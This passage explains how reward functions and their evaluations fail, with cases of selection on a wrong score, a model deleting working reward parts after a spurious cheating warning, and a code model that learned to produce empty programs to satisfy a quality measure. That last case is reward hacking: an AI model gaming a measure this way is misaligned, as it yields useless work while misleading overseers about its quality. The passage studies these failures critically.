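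The method fails when that score is wrong. Suppose the delivery company scores each draft only by how quickly the robot arrives. A correct reward function sends the robot along route B, which takes 5, but the draft that counts time twice sends it along route A, which takes 3, so the company keeps the faulty draft. Generating more drafts makes this worse, because it gives the company more chances to find one that does well on the wrong score.

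Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated runners. Their system warned the model of possible cheating whenever the reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. The running tasks had no definition of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero, while rewards were around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and the model kept deleting working parts of the reward. On one task, the final agents scored 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the original reward for the same number of episodes.

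An evaluation can also repeat the reward's mistake if both use the same measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that was trained only on a measure of code quality and learned to produce empty programs and comments. The same measure would have rated this output as excellent code. The review found several studies that measured their gains with the same instrument that had supplied the reward or labelled the training data.

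Even a sound score applies only to the conditions of the test. Knox and colleagues asked the groups that wrote the driving papers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight that replied had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove well. A reward function tuned this way may suit only one training method or one set of roads. A good reward function can also fail the test because the training went wrong.

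Gleave and colleagues give an example of a fault that such a test can't reveal. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent chooses A, so the draft passes. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent will choose C, the worst outcome. Someone who had ranked all three outcomes beforehand would have found the error without training an agent.
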